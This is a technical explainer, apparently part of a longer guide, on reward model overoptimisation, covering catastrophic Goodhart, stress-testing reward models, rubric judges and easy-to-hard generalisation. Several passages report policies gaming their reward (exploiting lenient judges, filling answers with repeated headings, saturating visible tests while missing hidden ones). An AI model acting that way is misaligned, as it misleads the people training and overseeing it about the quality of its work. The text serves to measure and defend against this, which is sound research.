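A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme errors are common enough. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies reach an arbitrarily high learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

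The construction makes responses that score above a high threshold $t$ appear with probability $10/t$. This raises the average score by at least about 10, whatever the threshold. The table shows what this requires for two tails.

| Threshold $t$ | New probability | KL if the tail is $e^{-t}$ | KL if the tail is $1/t^3$ | Chi-squared if the tail is $1/t^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
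| 100,000 | 0.01% | 10.0 | 0.002 | 10 million |

With the exponential tail, the policy's KL divergence from the base policy is about 10 at either threshold, but with the heavy tail it is almost zero if the target scores are extreme enough. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base policy can't have a noticeably higher true reward, so nearly all of the gain in learned reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

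This result doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality, but it does assume that the score depends only on the finished text and has a finite average. It proves only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, in which case quality could still improve.

They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. Independent normal noise is one example of such errors.

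Independence between the error and the true reward is essential here. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model is exact for very good and very bad responses, but it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to middling ones, those within one standard deviation of average. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. But a middling response scores above 6 about once in 800 draws, while a response whose true reward is above 6 appears about once in a billion. Selecting ever higher scores therefore mostly selects middling responses. Kwa and colleagues say the average true reward eventually approaches 0. It actually approaches 1, because the best middling responses need the least noise to reach a high score, but in either case the true reward stops improving.

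Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see whether real ones are heavy-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found one that scored 1.9 points above average. However, the sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. These results suggest light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the overoptimisation seen in other experiments probably comes from errors that depend on quality.

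### Limiting the effect of extreme scores

Zhang and colleagues replied in 2026 with a proof that a different penalty, Rényi divergence, prevents the runaway scores. Rényi divergence is a family that includes KL as a limiting case. Its order-2 version is $\log(1+\chi^2)$, so limiting it also limits the chi-squared divergence. For a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on the Rényi divergence caps the average learned reward. The cap holds because pursuing more extreme scores increases the chi-squared divergence, as the last column of the table above shows.

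The theorem limits the learned reward but doesn't guarantee any improvement in the true reward. The experiments had to create the problem artificially, by raising a small reward model's scores to powers of up to 10 or adding heavy-tailed noise. Under those conditions, training with a KL penalty was unstable, and a higher learned reward didn't always mean a higher gold reward. The relationship between the two rewards was steadier with higher-order Rényi penalties.

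A simpler remedy is to limit the reward's range. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the Bradley-Terry probability that a response beats a reference response, which lies between 0 and 1. A limited reward can't have heavy tails, but it can still be wrong about rare responses. In the earlier example, the flawed responses scored only 1, and the best policy still wrote them 69% of the time. Kwa and colleagues add that a limit distorts the goal when extreme outcomes matter, as in stock trading, where a few large gains and losses dominate the result.

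Kwa's forum version of the work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, mentions capping how much the odds of any action can rise as another option. If no response can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the base policy, a flaw that starts in one response in 10,000 can appear in at most 1% of responses, however high its score. The cap also limits excellent responses that the base policy rarely writes.

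## Testing a reward model by optimising against it

In a stress test, testers optimise against the reward model on tasks where they also have a trusted score, and check whether that score rises along with the reward model's. This measures the damage that the particular model's errors do. Bounds based on ordinary behaviour must instead allow for the worst errors a reward model could contain, so they guarantee little once optimisation is strong.

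### The procedure

1. Freeze the reward model and choose a gold measure, such as checkable answers, expert labels or a stronger judge. Keep it out of training altogether, including the choice of settings.
2. Set aside prompts like those of the planned run, and score the starting policy's responses on both measures.
3. Raise the optimisation pressure in stages. With best-of-n, double $n$ each time. With reinforcement learning, save a copy of the policy every 20 steps or so.
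4. At each stage, score the same responses with the learned reward and the gold measure, and plot both averages.
5. Find the point where the gold curve stops following the learned one, and read responses from before and after it.
6. Carry on well beyond the pressure planned for the real run.

Optimising harder than planned shows how much margin there is before the gold score starts to fall. In one of the 2026 runs described below, the gold score peaked at around step 240, so a test that ended at step 200 would have shown both the reward model's score and the gold score rising.

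Reward models have no natural zero or scale, so the two curves need a common zero and scale. Gao and colleagues shifted every score so that the starting policy averaged 0 and divided the gold score by its standard deviation. They then rescaled the learned score so that its predicted preferences fitted a validation set. Judges that mark criteria as met or unmet already share a scale, from 0 to 100%.

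### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Best-of-n is the easier way to apply pressure, because it needs no training and its KL divergence follows from $n$ alone. To derive the formula given earlier, rank all the responses the policy could write by learned score, and let $u$ be a response's position, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random response is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, because the other $n-1$ responses must all fall below it. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

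$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the best of $n$. The divergence grows very slowly with $n$ and is only 10.0 for 60,000 responses.

The derivation assumes that no two responses tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as an upper bound, and the true value can be much lower when the policy has few distinct answers. For a policy that says only "yes" or "no", each half the time, the KL divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ is. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a tighter bound for such cases. It averages $\log\big((1-(1-p)^n)/p\big)$ over the selected responses, where $p$ is the probability that the original policy writes the selected response. For the yes-or-no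 policy with $n = 16$, this bound is 0.69, while the simple formula gives 1.84.

One large pool of responses is enough to estimate the whole curve. Sort $N$ responses to a prompt by learned score, and let $R_{(i)}$ be the gold reward of the $i$-th lowest. The average gold reward of best-of-$n$ over every possible subset of $n$ is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, R_{(i)}$$

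With four responses and $n = 2$, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6 for the second, third and fourth. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind because it is much less noisy than repeated random draws. The advantage disappears as $n$ approaches $N$, because a single response per prompt then determines the result, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest $n$ of interest.

### The shape of the gold curve

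The standard measurements date from 2022. Gao and colleagues used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters and described its gold reward as a function of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. Two formulas fitted best:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both methods, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down, but the coefficients' values differ. The gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. The reward formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

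As an example, let $\alpha$ be 1 and $\beta$ be 0.3 for best-of-n, and suppose the learned reward rises by $1.2d$.

| $n$ | KL | $d$ | Gain in learned reward | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 2.56 | 0.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.16 |

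Most of the benefit arrives by $n = 16$, and the gold reward changes little around its peak. Between 43 and 256 responses, the learned reward rises by more than half a point while the gold reward falls by only 0.07. A small test would miss that fall. If the difference between the two selected responses has a standard deviation of 1 from prompt to prompt, it takes about 900 prompts to bring the 95% margin of error down to the size of the fall. At 1,000 responses, the decline is nearly three times as large and much easier to detect, which is another reason to test beyond the planned optimisation pressure.

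Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold reward well. The smooth curve is an average over many prompts, and results for single prompts are erratic. For a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the policy's best of 10 responses was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a wrong answer about tornadoes. Its learned score was much higher (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was lower (−0.34 against 0.48).

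### Larger reward models and more data

Gao and colleagues tested reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, each trained on 90,000 comparisons. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of model size. For reinforcement learning, they could fit the results with a constant $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ that fell as the reward model grew, so larger reward models gave a higher peak at a greater distance. A team could therefore stress-test several small reward models and use the trend to estimate where the peak will be for a larger one.

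More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much new data raised the gold score substantially, but repeating the same data four times made no difference. Weak evidence suggested that reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data. That would make validation loss a useful guide within one family of models, but the earlier PPO comparisons showed that the rule doesn't hold across reward models from different makers.

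Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the missing law for data. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied gold preferences, and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 of them. For each one, the researchers found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, the peak gain followed

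$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

When the preferences were noiseless, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained 48% to 57%. Growth in $\log M$ fitted the results for the smallest reward model about equally well, so only the results for the larger two support the square root. Under either formula, the returns diminish severely. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by 40%.

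Their theory explains why. Treat each response's quality as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. A policy within a KL divergence of $K$ also can't gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The gain is therefore at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

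where $p$ is the share of those responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, further optimisation has no information left to use. With 300,000 comparisons and $p$ at 1%, that happens at a divergence of about 8.7. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset, so the formula gives a rough scale for the test and can't replace it.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement attributed to more comparisons may therefore come from more varied prompts. They did not train any policies with reinforcement learning, but they obtained similar curves by reweighting sampled responses to imitate the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

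### Best-of-n or reinforcement learning

Best-of-n can only select responses that the starting policy already writes, so it will rarely find a flaw that appears once in a million responses. Reinforcement learning starts each update from the previous policy, so it can build up behaviour that the original policy would almost never produce. A reward model that will serve as a training signal needs both tests, with best-of-n first because a clear failure there makes the reinforcement learning run unnecessary.

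The two tests need different measures of optimisation pressure. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same stage of improvement or overoptimisation, so a safe divergence for one method can't be inferred from the other. The methods looked more alike when gold reward was plotted against learned reward, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two rewards and then reached a higher peak in gold reward.

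In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with different KL penalties had about the same gold reward at any given divergence. A penalty only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. The test should include a run with the planned penalty, to see where the policy settles, and one without it, to see how gold reward changes at larger divergences in case the penalty turns out too weak.

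Each run should start from a fresh policy, since a policy trained alongside the reward model may avoid the reward model's worst errors. Repeating the run with different random seeds takes a lot of compute but is necessary, because one run may find a loophole that another misses.

### A judge with a list of criteria

Two studies from 2026 applied this test to rubrics, which are weighted lists of marking criteria. A language model marks each criterion, such as "lists at least three symptoms", as met or unmet.

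Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with two judges, on medical and on science questions. Before training, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of their three-model panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. The researchers then trained the policies for up to 475 steps and had the panel grade their responses to 300 test prompts every 25 steps.

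Their main measure, the exploitation rate, looks only at criteria that the training judge has just begun to credit. It is the share of that new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

| Questions | Training judge | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
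|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no trend |

The third column is a share of all criteria and the fourth is a share of new credits, so training accounts for only part of the difference between them. The rise within the weak-judge runs is better evidence of training's effect. Some of that rise may still occur because new credits are more likely to be mistakes once the policy has met the criteria it can actually meet. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.360 by step 450.

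The judges made similar mistakes in all four runs. Of the 53,447 credits they gave wrongly, 36% were for meeting only part of a criterion, 35% for content that was implied or missing, and 29% for content that was related but too vague. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Testers could include such cases in a held-out set before training.

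Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal for when to stop that doesn't need the panel. They sampled responses from the policy with the criteria in its instructions, and measured how much less likely those responses were without the criteria. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The signal can't detect faults in the criteria themselves.

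### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on benchmarks not used in training. The training judge was again GPT-4o-mini, and the gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, both judges scored the policy's responses to 1,000 hard medical prompts or 368 science prompts.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, both scores rose at first. On the medical prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% and then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science prompts, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

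One proposed method removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, and removes the same part for all responses to a prompt. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the "well-organised" criterion then earns credit for the summary only some of the time. The table gives gold scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy and the share of criteria that the training judge accepted but the gold judge rejected.

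| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: steps 400–600 | Medical: overclaimed | Science: peak | Science: steps 400–600 | Science: overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout barely changed the peaks but slowed the decline afterwards. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell by 16 points. Dropping similar criteria together helped further in most comparisons, because no near-copy of a dropped criterion was left to reward the same shortcut.

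The medical gains are small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical prompts. Two runs with half the criteria dropped scored 26.2% and 23.1% over the same steps, and the one run without dropout scored 23.2%. The seven-point gain on science is larger than the 3.1-point difference between the two dropout runs, but it comes from single runs.

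### Diverging curves and constant gaps

The simplest gap measure is the training judge's average score minus the gold judge's. When all criteria count equally, it equals the share of criteria the training judge overclaims minus the share it underclaims. At step 600 of the medical run without dropout, the training judge accepted 87.7% of desirable criteria and the gold judge accepted 48.7%. The 39-point gap is the 41.5% overclaimed minus the 2.5% underclaimed, so nearly all the disagreement was in one direction.

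The size of a gap says little about reward hacking, because one judge may simply be more lenient. Suppose the true quality at step $t$ is $R_t$, and each judge adds a fixed bias:

$$\hat R_t = R_t + b, \qquad G_t = R_t + g$$

The gap is always $b - g$, and both scores change by the same amount as true quality. The scores can move in opposite directions only if at least one judge's errors change as the policy changes.

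A widening gap between the training judge's score and the gold judge's is also limited evidence of exploitation, because it can arise when the gold judge is simply stricter. Suppose the training judge's score is $0.3 + R$ and the gold judge's is $0.5R$, where $R$ is true quality. If $R$ improves from 0.3 to 0.6, the gap grows from 0.45 to 0.60 without any exploitation. A gold score that levels off is ambiguous too, since it may have reached the top of the gold judge's scale. The clearest sign of exploitation is a gold score that falls while the training judge's score rises.

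Even then, the change may be in the gold judge's errors. The judge might mark down long answers, for example, just as training makes answers longer. Reading the responses helps to settle this. Yang and colleagues found that late responses from the policy trained without dropout were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, and that all those to science questions reached the maximum length. Mahmoud and colleagues found that scores on HealthBench, a separate benchmark, peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, which makes a fault peculiar to the panel less likely.

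### Errors that both judges share

If a gold judge makes the same mistakes as the training judge, the test will not detect them. The learned reward's gain is the sum of real improvement, error that both judges share, and error that only the training judge makes. If these are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, the learned score rises by 2.0 and the gold score by 1.4, so 70% of the gain appears real when only 25% is. With more optimisation pressure, shared errors could keep both scores rising while quality falls.

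The rubric is a shared source of error in these studies. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel preferred the policy trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Answers nearly tripled in length. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content.

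The size of that reversal is uncertain. The models judging without rubrics were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, which probably counted against the trained policy. Overall quality also fell by only 0.24 points on HealthBench prompts, compared with 1.02 on the study's own prompts. But it fell on both sets, and a gold measure that used only the rubrics would not have shown the decline.

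Gao and colleagues' gold model has the same limitation. For the riddle about holes and water, it scored "A sponge" at 0.48 and a wrong answer about potholes at 0.55. Because the experiment uses the gold model's scores as ground truth, the pothole answer counts as an improvement. Using judges from several companies reduces shared errors, and so does adding a different kind of measure, such as a program that checks answers or a sample of expert labels.

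### Policies that are better at finding flaws

A reward model can pass with one policy and fail with a more capable one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, and in an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks led to a lower true reward, and in four of those the change was abrupt. In the traffic simulation described earlier, smaller networks let the car on the ramp merge while larger ones learned to stop it, so testing only the smaller networks would not have revealed the problem.

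In some settings, longer training, finer control over actions or better observations also lowered the true reward, as larger networks did. The learned behaviour often scored worse on the true reward even though the flawed reward remained positively correlated with it. But Pan and colleagues chose what to count as the true reward, and two of the failures depend on that choice. For example, larger networks gave safer insulin treatment, which counts as a failure because the true reward was the patient's cost. One flawed reward in the Atari game worked better with larger networks because more skilful flying also earned more points.

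Results for language models are more mixed. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel scored the larger policies higher, but the exploitation rate rose by about 25 points at every size.

Other studies from 2025 and 2026 find both thresholds and improvements:

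- In the environment tested by *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), visible reward hacking appears only above a certain model size. By then, direct questioning also shows that the model has some grasp of how its evaluator works.
- *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that optimising a visible reward reliably raised it, while hidden safety performance failed to improve and sometimes got worse.
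- *SpecBench* (2026) finds that coding agents of all strengths nearly saturate the tests they can see. Stronger models do better on hidden tests, so their gap is smaller, but none closes it.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) finds that reward hacking on programming problems declined as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable.

The last two results compare finished models, which differ in training as well as ability. Stronger models may exploit tests less because they can solve the task honestly, or because their developers trained them not to. In either case, a policy trained directly against a flawed reward model could still exploit it. A team should therefore run the stress test with a policy at least as capable as the one in the planned run, and repeat the test when the policy changes. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that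 their curves may not hold for policies that can.

### What a pass supports

A pass is evidence that a higher learned score came with a higher gold score for that policy and those prompts, up to the optimisation pressure tested. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on a fixed test set, because the responses come from the same process that will search for the reward model's errors. A pass can't show that the gold measure was right, or that harder tasks would give the same result.

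Averages can also hide rare but severe failures. If 1% of the optimised responses lose five standard deviations of gold reward, the average falls by only 0.05 standard deviations, less than the decline that took 900 prompts to detect in the example above. Testers should count the responses that fall below an acceptable gold score at each stage, and read the worst of them. If the reward model passes, the record should include that count, the policy, the prompts, the optimisation method, the highest pressure reached and the smallest decline the test could have detected.

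## Whether a check on easy tasks holds for hard ones

A team usually wants to use a reward model on tasks harder than the ones it can label. Good results on the labelled tasks carry over only if the reward model scores both kinds of task in much the same way, and the team can't tell from the labelled tasks alone whether it does.

### Two reward models that no labelled test can separate

Suppose two reward models, $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$, give the same score to every response on the labelled tasks, but on all other tasks $\hat R_2$ gives the negative of $\hat R_1$'s score. Accuracy, correlation, distance, stress-test results and any other measure computed on the labelled tasks will be identical for both. On the other tasks, they rank every pair of responses in opposite order, so if one ranks 90% of pairs correctly, the other ranks only 10% correctly. Collecting more labels of the same kind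 won't show which model is better.

Without further assumptions, a labelled test therefore supports only a wide range. If $u$ is the share of the planned tasks that nobody can label and $a$ is the accuracy on the rest, then

$$(1-u)\,a \;\le\; \text{overall accuracy} \;\le\; (1-u)\,a + u$$

With 95% accuracy on labelled tasks and half of the planned tasks unlabelled, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 47.5% to 97.5%.

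Nobody would train the sign-flipped model by accident, but the same problem arises with a more realistic pair. One reward model scores a response on its argument, and the other on confident wording and a tidy layout. On easy tasks, good responses usually have all of these qualities, so the two models may agree almost everywhere. A team that expects a good score on easy tasks to carry over to hard ones is assuming that its model is like the first. Such assumptions sometimes hold. In PointMaze, distances measured in the original maze also identified the bad rewards after the wall had moved.

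### Averages over easy and hard tasks

Even when a test set includes hard tasks, a single average can hide poor performance on them. Suppose one reward model orders 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard pairs correctly, and another manages 91% and 85%. If 90% of the pairs are easy, the first model has the higher average, 91.5% to 90.4%.

| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Average, 90% easy and 10% hard | Average, half and half |
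|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 60% | 91.5% | 77.5% |
| Second | 91% | 85% | 90.4% | 88.0% |

A team that tests on the mostly easy mix would choose the first model. If training then uses equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, that choice lowers accuracy by more than ten points. The 60% score on hard pairs is also imprecise. A test set of 1,000 pairs with the 90/10 mix has only 100 hard ones, so the score has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way and is barely distinguishable from guessing.

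Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found this kind of masking when they trained five models, each on one difficulty level of the MATH competition problems, and tested each model on all five levels. The models' average scores were nearly identical. But the gap between the model trained on a given level and the average of the other four on that level widened sharply as the problems got harder. Models trained on hard levels also did well on easy problems, but those trained on easy levels struggled with hard ones.

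An ordinary held-out split doesn't show whether a model will do well on harder tasks either. When Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH's training questions, it scored 74.0% on the test questions, the same as when they trained it on the test questions themselves. The two sets are so alike that doing well on the unseen questions is little evidence about anything harder.

### Why accuracy falls as tasks get harder

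Labels tend to be for easy tasks, because these are cheaper to label and people trust the results more. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used science, maths and computing questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, which had 1,143 at high-school level but only 603 at college level. They also cite evidence that people with or studying for a PhD get as many as 40% of some specialised physics problems wrong, even though these have objective answers.

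Discarding disputed labels makes the imbalance worse. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, and each rater is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If raters make their mistakes independently, two of them agree on 90.5% of easy pairs but only 52% of hard ones. Keeping only the agreed labels leaves a set in which 64% of the pairs are easy, and 31% of the labels on hard pairs are still wrong.

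Signs of quality that are reliable on easy tasks can also become unreliable on harder ones. *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that had to sort voice recordings into 12 commands. Because of a wrong file path, every test recording loaded as silence, and the agent labelled all 158,538 of them "unknown". Its log showed no errors. The agent also tested its own models incorrectly in 32% of attempts at easier tasks and 57% of attempts at harder ones, and mistakes of this sort still end in a valid submission. A judge that relied on a clean log would therefore be wrong more often on the harder tasks.

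Raters' mistakes on hard tasks may follow a pattern, which is worse than random error. Suppose that on 30% of hard pairs, raters choose the wrong response because it sounds more confident. A reward model that makes the same choices as the raters scores 100% against their labels, although it is right on only 70% of the pairs. A reward model that is right on 90% of the pairs, with mistakes unrelated to the raters', scores 66%, so the test ranks the less accurate model much higher.

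Hard tasks also need a more capable policy, whose wrong answers tend to be more convincing. Even if the judge detects them as well as before, its rewards become less reliable when success is rare. The success detector described earlier, which has a precision of 95% when half of all attempts succeed, would have a precision of 15% on tasks where only 1% do, so most of the reward would go to failures.

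### Hard to do and hard to check

Some hard tasks are easy to label. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean, and the result is exact however difficult the theorem is. People only have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, as an example of hard tasks without known solutions to learn from, but a formal proof of any of them would be as easy to label as a formal proof of a school exercise.

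| | A program or measurement supplies the label | Only people's judgement supplies the label |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | A school arithmetic problem | Which of two greetings sounds friendlier |
| Hard | A formal proof of a major theorem | Which of two research proposals is better |

Research contains both kinds of hard task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, each with a numerical score for the result. The model under test chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent ran them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's scores with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A team could test a reward model for this work directly, because the experiments' results show which choices were good.

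frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, draws the same distinction within AI safety research. Anyone can measure how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. It is much harder to put a number on whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

Some proposals can be partially labeled, but only after time has passed. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models a snapshot of the research literature from 2025 and scored their proposals by how closely they matched what the same research communities published in 2026. This label measures what researchers chose to work on, which may not be what was most worth doing.

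If the hard tasks can be checked, a team can put some of them in the test set. If they can't, the team has to extrapolate from tasks that can. Adding harder mathematics to the test doesn't remove the need to extrapolate, because a reward model might judge proofs by features that research proposals don't have.

### Experiments where easy supervision was enough

Hase and colleagues trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. They compared the results with two references: the same model trained on hard questions, and the same model with no training on the task. The share of the possible improvement that easy training delivers is

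$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score after easy training} - \text{score with no training}}{\text{score after hard training} - \text{score with no training}}$$

If a model scores 50% on hard questions with no training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, easy training has recovered 80% of the gap. On four question sets, ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects, easy training usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Hase and colleagues think the models had already learned what they needed from their original training text, and that examples of any difficulty were enough to get them to use it. They also report that the benefit may decline when the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions is large enough.

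Sun and colleagues trained reward models on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3, then used them to score solutions to problems from all five levels. They chose answers by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions end in 12 and score 0.2 each, and two end in 15 and score 0.8 and 0.9, the vote picks 15, with a total of 1.7 against 0.6.

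Weighted voting beat a plain majority vote, especially on levels 4 and 5. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test across all levels when the reward model helped choose among 1,024 solutions. A majority vote over 256 solutions from a model of the same size reached 43% to 46%, depending on the training data. The reward models were also useful in reinforcement learning, where a policy trained with human supervision on only the easy levels could outperform policies trained on the correct answers for all five levels.

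The setting probably favours transfer. All the problems come from one collection, and an algebra mistake looks much the same at level 2 as at level 5. The reward models could also learn from labels on individual steps, so assessing a long solution to a hard problem partly meant judging small, familiar steps.

In October 2026, Naik and colleagues found transfer across more varied tasks. Their agent built prediction models for Kaggle competitions, public contests that rank entries on a leaderboard. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked the agent's work against 19 criteria and reported failures to the agent. Nearly all the criteria came from the agent's past attempts at 38 easier competitions, which mostly used tables of data. The researchers then applied the same criteria unchanged to 54 harder competitions, including some with images, audio and molecules.

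| Supervision | Easier competitions | Harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| The 19 criteria, unchanged | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| The 19 criteria plus new ones for each task | 69.0 | 36.1 |
| DataPRM, a trained reward model | 54.6 | 23.1 |

The unchanged criteria raised the agent's average leaderboard percentile, based on the best of five attempts, by 6.5 points on the easier competitions and 6.3 on the harder ones. Naik and colleagues explain the similar gains by the kind of errors the criteria target. The agent tended to try too few kinds of model and to repeat nearly identical experiments, whatever the data. The criteria it failed most often were also broadly the same on the easier and harder competitions.

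The harder competitions also had problems that the list didn't cover. Criteria written for each task added 4.3 points on the harder competitions and 1.7 on the easier ones. One criterion was that the predicted time until an earthquake can't be negative.

This is evidence that the feedback was useful, which it could be even if some scores were wrong. The agent also never trained on the scores, so it could not have learned to exploit them. But the comparison does give slight support to checking on easy tasks. The criteria helped on both the easier and harder competitions, and DataPRM lowered the percentile on both, so a team that had tested only on the easier ones would have kept the right supervisor.

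### An experiment with ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divided the tasks more finely and found much less transfer. For each of six question sets, they estimated every question's difficulty from the published results of more than 4,000 language models, using a formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

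Here $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is a question's difficulty. This is the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, but it compares a model with a question instead of comparing two responses.

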